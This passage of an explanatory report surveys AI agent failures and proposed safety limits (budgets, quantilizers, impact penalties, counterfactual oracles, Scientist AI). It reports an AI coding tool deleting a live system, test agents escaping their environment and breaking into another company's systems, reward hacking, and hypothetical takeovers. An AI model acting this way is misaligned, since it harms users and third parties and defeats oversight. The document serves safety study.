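An outage at Amazon is harder to classify. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing business, let its AI coding tool Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter gave this account to the Financial Times, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*.

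Amazon denies that AI was the cause. It blames "misconfigured access controls", which it calls user error, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person working by hand. It says the interruption affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It also denies the newspaper's report of a second outage involving its AI tools. But TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

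Both accounts could be true. Kiro may have chosen to delete the system, and faulty access controls may have allowed it to. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, which would help whichever cause mattered more.

The outage would have looked the same to customers whatever the cause, so outsiders can't tell what kind of failure this was without knowing what the engineers asked for or what Kiro had worked out about the system. If the engineers wanted a small repair and Kiro thought they wanted the system rebuilt, it misread them. If it didn't realise that customers were using the system, it blundered. If it knew and went ahead because rebuilding was the surest way to get a clean result, it did what the imaginary system did to the engineer's bridge.

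### Separating steady errors from random ones

We can learn more about a failure by repeating the task and seeing whether the system fails in the same way each time. Hägele and colleagues used this idea to split error into bias and variance. Suppose the engineer's bridge has 20 cracked bolts, and she asks each of two agents to count them four times.

| Agent | Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error |
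|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24, 26, 24, 26 | 25 | 25 | 1 | 26 |
| B | 15, 25, 15, 25 | 20 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The agents are about equally inaccurate, but almost all of A's error is bias and all of B's is variance. In the study's terms, A's incoherence is 1/26, or about 4%, and B's is 100%. Averaging four independent answers from each agent would cut the variance to a quarter, reducing B's error from 25 to 6.25 but A's only from 26 to 25.25.

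Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect of averaging with a real model, o4-mini, on science questions. But they point out that averaging is impractical for agents acting in the world, because people usually can't reset the world between attempts. The engineer, for example, can't undo a demolition and try it again.

In a small experiment, the researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias shrank faster. The models seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it. This is mildly reassuring about the risk that a system will pursue the wrong goal, but only if its developers gave it the right one to learn.

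The researchers make this condition explicit by splitting bias further:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{learning}} + \text{bias}_{\text{objective}}$$

The first part is the gap between what the system does on average and what its objective rewards, and the second is the gap between what the objective rewards and what the developers wanted. If agent A learned from old records that wrongly list 25 cracked bolts, its average of 25 matches its objective, and its whole bias of 5 comes from the objective. More training on the same records would not reduce it. Hägele and colleagues believe that the tasks in their study had no meaningful fault of this kind. They worry that where such a fault exists, it will cause most of the remaining error as models become more capable and their other errors shrink.

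The study therefore provides little evidence about the ExploitGym agents, whose objective rewarded the right string no matter how an agent got it. It also tested much less capable models from 2025.

### What critics of the study say

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM objects that the study gives "incoherence" a narrow technical meaning but then moves towards the everyday one. The study uses the word to mean only that a system's errors vary from one attempt to the next, while most people would use it for behaviour that serves no goal.

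The Hugging Face attack shows why this matters. Score a run 1 if the agent joins the attack and 0 if it does not, so that 0 is the right result. If agents join in a share $q$ of runs, then

$$\text{bias}^2 = q^2, \qquad \text{variance} = q(1-q), \qquad \text{incoherence} = 1-q$$

Incoherence is 10% when $q$ is 0.9, roughly the rate among the agents already on the message board. If better safeguards cut $q$ to 0.01, incoherence would rise to 99%, but the one agent in a hundred that still joined might plan its break-in just as carefully. High incoherence can therefore mean that deliberate overreach is rare rather than aimless.

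*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the conclusion. The main experiment groups questions by how long models reason about them and shows more incoherence where they reason longer. But harder questions also take longer, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. To address this, they compared long and short attempts at the same question and found that the long ones were much more incoherent, although about as accurate. This is a better test, but a model may also reason for longer because it is already confused, so the longer reasoning may not be what causes the incoherence.

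A third critic, in *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the main finding but thinks it mixes at least three kinds of failure, each with its own cause and remedy.

The study grew out of a 2023 theory by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. On an invented scale, an agent with a capability of 100 that applies 30% of it coherently has an effective capability of 30, while an agent with a capability of 20 that applies 90% coherently has 18. A very capable agent could therefore do more harm than a weak one, even if it is less coherent.

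The agents of July 2026 crashed their own runs, accidentally impersonated each other and blocked each other's work. One agent complained that others had ignored its requests to pause. The agents still got into another company's systems, because hundreds of them kept working towards the same goal for days.

### Scoring misreadings and harmful means separately

In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan propose measuring the gap between what a person asked an AI agent to do and what it did, judged by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. This would show whether an agent misunderstood a request or used harmful means to fulfil it, which a measure of how errors vary can't do. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality.

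The proposal distinguishes two kinds of bad genie. The first takes a request literally and produces something the user never meant. Asked to deal with spam calls, it might change the user's phone number. It is named after Dionysus, who granted King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. The second does what the user wanted but harms other people along the way, for example by hacking an airline to book a seat on a full flight. It is named after the golem, a clay figure in Jewish legend that went too far in guarding its community. A single failure can be of both kinds.

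In this report's terms, a Dionysus failure is often a misreading and a golem failure is usually a design fault, but the match isn't exact. An agent might know that the user wants to keep the phone number and still change it because its objective counts only spam calls. To tell a misreading from a design fault, testers would have to look at the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, as METR's investigators did.

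Schneier and Raghavan would score the two kinds of failure both separately and together, judge each system by its worst behaviour, and weight every failure by the harm it would cause. The weighting could change which agent looks safer. Suppose that in 1,000 bookings, one agent makes ten silly $50 purchases, while another hacks an airline once and causes $100,000 of damage. The second agent fails a tenth as often but does 200 times as much harm. The score would also have to reflect whether an agent does its job, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by refusing every request.

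They also want testers to run the same model with different tools and different amounts of freedom, to find out which restrictions keep it from misbehaving. OpenAI's hundredfold result came from this kind of comparison.

The tests could be dangerous. Schneier and Raghavan want realistic copies of real systems, tools that agents can misuse, and some tasks that no agent can complete honestly. ExploitGym had much the same features, and its agents escaped. Clive Robinson raised this objection in a comment on the essay, which appeared on Schneier's blog three days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Robinson compared such a test to leaving a toddler in a room with a gun safe to see whether the safe holds, and doubted that anyone could isolate a realistic copy of a large system.

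Readers also disagreed with the essay about who is responsible for an agent's behaviour. Schneier and Raghavan think users should be accountable for the plain intent of what they ask, so if an agent violates a reasonable request, the agent is at fault rather than the user. Another reader, Chris Heinz, replied that a company that builds a bridge from steel with a 10–15% chance of collapse can't defend itself by saying it never meant the bridge to fall. Heinz's comparison seems fair for agents already known to be unreliable, although it applies better to the companies that build and deploy them than to someone who asks for a plane ticket.

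## Limits that could keep a truthful system from going to extremes

A different design might prevent a system from doing harm by following its objective. Researchers have proposed changing what a system gains from an extreme plan, or which plans it will consider. Most of these proposals predate the AI agents of 2026, and few researchers have tried them on capable systems.

### Budgets and good-enough targets

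The simplest limit is a cap on time and computing power. The developers of the Riemann machine could allow it one week and a thousand processors, and score any plan that uses more as a failure. A plan to take over the world's computers would then count as a failure, however much it raised the chance of a correct answer.

Like a deadline, a budget works only if it is part of the objective, and it has to count the right things. If it counts only the machine's own processors, the machine can start a helper program on someone else's computer while using almost none of its budget, and the helper may still be running after the deadline.

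Developers could also lower the target. Suppose the bridge system gets full marks for any plan $a$ that gives at least a 95% chance of a true answer:

$$U(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(\text{true answer} \mid a) \ge 0.95 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The ultrasound scan gives 98% and pulling out the bolts gives 99.9%, so both plans meet the target and score 1. The system no longer has a reason to prefer pulling out the bolts, or any reason to avoid it. A *satisficer* is usually defined as a system that takes the first plan that meets the target, so the bridge survives if the system happens to consider the scan first.

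A target of a 95% chance of success gives even less protection on hard questions. If honest work has a 1% chance of settling the Riemann hypothesis and only a takeover would raise that chance to 95%, a machine required to meet the target would have to take over.

Giving an agent a task with a natural end does not guarantee that it will stop. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Like the Riemann machine, this agent always gains more from checking its result again than from stopping. A target of 95% certainty limits the checking, because an agent that is already 98% sure gains nothing from another count. But the checking becomes endless again if developers also ask the agent to make as sure as possible that it has reached 95%.

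A satisficer might also build a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to reach a target. The bridge system could start a second AI, tell it to find the true answer by any means, and be confident of passing 95%.

One limit on time has done well in tests with language models. Shah and colleagues describe how Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained agents to write tests for a program and then write the program. An agent rewarded for passing its own tests can gain by making them easy. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by not training the two steps together on the final result, and by having an overseer reward tests that looked useful. But a crude version of this training may produce agents that can't plan far ahead. Shah and colleagues call the work a notable exception because, when they wrote in 2025, nobody had tried most such limits on frontier systems.

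### Choosing at random among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design that does more than permit moderation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes this design, called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It then ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the best fraction $q$.

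Since the quantilizer draws from a fraction $q$ of the original distribution, no action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. If the harm an action does is never negative, then

$$\text{expected harm from the quantilizer} \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected harm from ordinary behaviour}$$

Suppose one bridge inspector in a million would pull out every bolt, doing $50 million of damage, and nothing else inspectors do causes any harm. The expected damage from an ordinary inspection is then $50. Pulling the bolts gives the surest answer, so it falls in the best tenth of plans, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ is ten times as likely as an inspector to choose it, which raises the expected damage to $500. A maximiser would choose it every time and do $50 million of damage. The quantilizer's guarantee is attractive because it holds even if nobody has defined harm or thought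 of the bolts.

The same arithmetic also limits success. If one attempt in a million by ordinary mathematicians would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has at most a one-in-100,000 chance. To get even odds, its developers would have to set $q$ to two in a million, and the guarantee would then allow 500,000 times the ordinary harm. Quantilizers are therefore best suited to jobs that people already do fairly well.

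Taylor also showed that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster takes six unusual steps, and a person has a one-in-ten chance of taking each, so the person takes all six one time in a million. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately from the best tenth of options will take all six every time if the unusual step always makes up that tenth. Choosing among whole plans would keep the chance at one in 100,000, but then the system couldn't respond freely to what happens along the way.

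The guarantee also depends on which actions count as ordinary. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid handing its job to a maximiser if that would be bizarre under the distribution it samples from. By 2026, however, engineers routinely hand jobs to AI agents, so a distribution copied from their behaviour would include such handoffs.

Shah and colleagues don't expect the benefits of satisficers or quantilizers to justify their drawbacks, because both weaken all of a system's planning, not only the dangerous part. Developers do use a related but looser method, which limits how far training can move a model from a trusted starting point. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats this method as a central defence against reward hacking, but adds that weaker optimisation does not repair an unreliable reward. Such limits usually apply to the model's average drift from the starting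 point, so training can still make a single rare action far more than ten times as likely.

### Charging for impact

The earlier sums charged the Riemann machine $\lambda c$ for harm and simply assumed a value for $c$. Impact penalties try to measure it without a list of everything people care about. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as

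$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward for the task, $b_t$ is a *baseline* state for comparison, and $d$ is the distance between the two states.

The baseline for measuring a system's impact is hard to choose. If it is the world on the day the system started, then repainting a bridge counts as impact, and the system has a reason to stop the painters. Developers could instead compare the world with how it would have been if the system had never acted. Lindner and colleagues illustrate a problem with this second baseline using a robot rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Because the vase would have broken without the robot, the robot lifts it, collects the reward, and puts it back on the belt to bring the world closer to the baseline.

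A system that only answers questions would have the same problem, because a useful answer changes what people do. If the system warns the engineer that her bridge is unsafe and she closes it, the world then differs from the one in which the system stayed silent, and persuading her to reopen the bridge would lower the penalty.

A *stepwise* baseline asks what would happen if the system did nothing from this moment on. That removes the reason to put the vase back, but it also removes good reasons to tidy up. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping is penalized at once because the wind might knock over the vase, and it gets no credit for closing the door behind it. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, for example when the system is driving a car on a motorway. Lindner and colleagues concluded in 2021 that nobody had found a baseline that allows only the good kind of undoing.

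Researchers have made more progress on measuring the distance. One measure, *attainable utility preservation*, is based on how much an action changes the system's ability to achieve a range of other goals. It counts both gains and losses, so a system can be penalized for gaining a great deal of power even if nobody gets hurt. It could also penalize disabling an off switch, which a count of injuries would miss.

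The penalty can also paralyse a system that predicts too well. In a chaotic world, every action eventually changes the weather, so a large $\lambda$ stops the system from doing anything, while a small one may not prevent real damage. Lindner and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for more capable systems, which can foresee more of these changes.

Tests of these penalties have mostly used toy worlds. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), most of the penalty designs that did best across all the test worlds used the stepwise baseline. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models in similar worlds without an impact penalty. One was a version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with a hidden score for safety. GPT-5-mini averaged 41.2 on the visible score and 34.8 on the hidden one, out of about 45 for each,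 and the other three models had somewhat larger gaps. The models did cause side effects, but the study did not test whether a penalty would reduce them.

The researchers in that study gave the models only the map and the possible moves. When they told one model its task in a different game, a boat race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still less than half the maximum. Some of what looks like reward hacking in such tests may therefore come from poor instructions.

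### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Impact penalties treat all influence alike, but an oracle needs a narrower fix that leaves it no reason to choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove that reason by changing when the oracle receives a reward.

The oracle writes its answer. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure* occurs: nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. With $I_E$ equal to 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward for an answer $o$ to a question about a quantity $F$ is

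$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule.

Scoring the oracle only when nobody reads its answer removes its motive to start a bank run. Suppose the bank has a 15% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. Announcing 99% would cause a panic if people read it, but that panic wouldn't improve the oracle's score. When nobody reads the answer, there is no panic, and a forecast of 99% has an expected squared error of 0.833, compared with 0.1275 for an honest 15%.

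The drawback is that the oracle describes a world in which nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In their simulation, publishing a forecast changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If the oracle correctly predicted that a company would make 6 with the forecast unread, publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones.

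When people want a warning, they often want to know what will happen if nobody acts. An engineer, for example, wants to know whether a bridge will fall without repairs so that she can prevent the collapse.

Other drawbacks are harder to accept. Every question needs an outcome that a machine can check. To ask whether a treatment works, doctors have to be ready to try it whenever the answer is erased. The oracle learns only when an answer is erased, so if that happens 1% of the time, it learns from about one question in 100, and one warning in 100 reaches nobody. People can't get around this by asking a second oracle, because the first might predict that they would, and its answer would then describe a world that the second had influenced. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes making the erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning, so that people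 read every real answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. An oracle that could reach other computers would still have the same reason as the Riemann machine to take them over, because more computing power would also make its unread answers more accurate. The proposal removes one motive and relies on containment to guard against the others. The company experiment shows that the scoring works as intended in a tiny network, but it did not test a capable system.

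### A predictor with no goals of its own

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to go further and design Scientist AI, the predictor mentioned earlier, so that it doesn't prefer any outcome over another. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed using it as a research assistant and as a guardrail for AI agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) set out the mathematical case.

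The Scientist AI plan starts with the data, because a model trained to continue human writing may pick up the aims of the people who wrote it. Scientist AI would store most text as a record of who claimed what, such as "the contractor wrote in May that the bridge is safe". "The bridge is safe" would be a separate statement, and the predictor would have to estimate its probability because its truth or falsity helps explain what the contractor and the inspectors wrote. When the engineer asks about the bridge, she should get that probability rather than an imitation of the contractor's answer.

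Training then fits the predictor to a fixed set of data. Nobody may reward a predictor, or choose between predictors, based on what happened after people used their answers. This rule would forbid the company with ten bank forecasters from keeping whichever did best after publication. If several forecasts would each come true once announced, separate code picks one by written criteria that people can inspect. The code also uses the predictor to estimate how much harm an answer might cause, and the system returns "noprediction" if the added risk is too high.

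The safety argument is about how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor anyway. In simplified form, its main result is

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training makes some predictors more likely than others. $C$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made such predictors at most a thousand times as common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because a catastrophe would require many coordinated underestimates of harm, and that $C$ is small because training never rewards the consequences of an answer.

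The inequality is useful only if both numbers are small, and the argument for a tiny $R$ seems less secure than the algebra. Coordinated errors can all come from one simple rule, as with the human simulator in the vault story, which gives thousands of wrong answers that fit together perfectly. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system has to explain its harder predictions in plain statements and give each a probability, so a dishonest pattern would create inconsistencies and raise the training error. That should help with anything the predictor can put into words. They concede that beliefs it can't express this way might escape this check, and that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is only partly solved.

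These limits also don't cover several dangers, including honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and agents built on top of the predictor. There are requirements for sorting claims from facts, but no finished method.

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the system. It launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume afirmă că a devenit mult mai* reports that LawZero announced a board including the historian Yuval Noah Harari in January 2026, and that Bengio had become much more hopeful about humanity's future. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the safety case in July. The case is progress on the theory, but it is an argument about a design, and the proposal still needs a test on a capable system.

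### Rules that come before the task

A predictor without goals can't replace the bolts. For systems that act, developers can rank some rules above the task. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends this approach in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that training will give AI systems strange drives, and that a superintelligence pursuing even slightly wrong goals would leave a world without value.

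Carlsmith accepts that training may well produce strange drives, and that pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals to the extreme would be disastrous. But he argues that developers need a system that follows instructions and rejects certain options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, rather than one with goals they would trust it to pursue without limit. He thinks a system's motives for rejecting those options matter more for safety than whether it shares people's long-term values.

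He compares such rules to filters. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action possible. In the same way, the bridge system would first discard every plan that damages the bridge, then take the best one left, which is the scan.

Carlsmith suspects that small errors matter less in a filter than in a goal. A program with a slightly wrong concept of a cat can still sort photographs well, but it may produce something strange when asked for the most cat-like image possible. A search for the highest score tends to find cases where the concept is wrong, while a filter only has to be right about the options that come up.

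The weakness in this argument is that a determined planner affects which options come up. If a rule forbids one harmful plan, the next best may be almost the same plan in a form the rule doesn't cover, as with the Outcome Pump and the burning building. Carlsmith calls this one of the two main problems. He thinks it is most serious for a system with very many routes to power, so he also wants people to limit what a system can reach. That is a reasonable answer for systems of intermediate ability, where he is most hopeful, but he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in a superintelligence.

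The other main problem Carlsmith raises is how much weight a rule should have. If the weight is too low, a large enough gain outweighs the rule, but if it is too high, the system may refuse useful work because of a tiny risk of breaking it. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a mistake, so developers have to find a balance.

A system also needs an acceptable way to fail. When honest work gave the Riemann machine a 1% chance, a takeover with slightly more than a 1% chance of working was worth trying. Now suppose the machine earns a score $g$ for reporting "I cannot do this". With no weight on harm, and $r$ as the chance that the takeover works, it attempts the takeover only if

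$$0.9999\,r > g$$

With $g = 0.5$, a takeover is worth attempting only if its chance of success is at least about 50%. But the machine will also give up on any question it has less than a 50% chance of answering honestly. That would be a serious loss in mathematics, where unlikely attempts sometimes succeed. Claude's first advance related to the Riemann hypothesis, for instance, came only after Sumner told it to try again. Developers could reduce the loss by giving credit for giving up only on tasks they know to be impossible, though a system that recognised those tasks might give up only on them.

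Unlike most of the other limits, rules of this kind have been tested on capable systems, with mixed results. The agents that attacked Hugging Face crossed limits they had understood, but such break-ins became far rarer when OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Rules can change what a model does, but models don't yet follow them reliably when the task is hard.

A good score for obedience can also be misleading. One of the worlds that Çağatan and Zhao used tests whether an agent accepts interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook the square that would shut it down for an object to collect and walked into it. This was a true misreading, and it made the model look safe by bringing its hidden score close to the best possible.

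### Whether people would accept the limits

All of these limits have downsides that companies may not want to accept. People want AI to do work as well as answer questions, and a firm that sells a system that only gives cautious answers could lose customers to one that sells an agent. Carlsmith agrees that there will be demand for systems that pursue results over years, and that, other things being equal, it will be harder for a system to make money if it can't break the law.

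One reply is that people don't need unlimited agents to get most of what they want. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent with goals. Shah and colleagues draw on Drexler's work to argue that tasks such as finding cures need deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. A system could do each part of the job with fixed resources while a person decides what comes next. Shah and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which do all the driving but let the passenger choose the destination and stop the car at any time.

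This is convincing for drug research, where people already check each stage. It is less convincing for work that is valuable because it is fast or doesn't need a person, such as defending a network against an attack at night. Carlsmith has a better reply for those cases. A customer may want an agent that plans for ten years, but hardly anyone needs one that plans for the whole future of the universe. The customer also has good reason to want the agent to obey the law. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, so that protection may have to come from regulation or liability.

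Bengio proposes letting people use agents, with a predictor that can veto their actions. The engineer would keep her maintenance robots, and Scientist AI would block the plan to pull out the bolts. But according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio thinks the predictor has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Somebody would therefore have to pay to train a second system on the scale of the leading models, which would cost far more than LawZero has raised.
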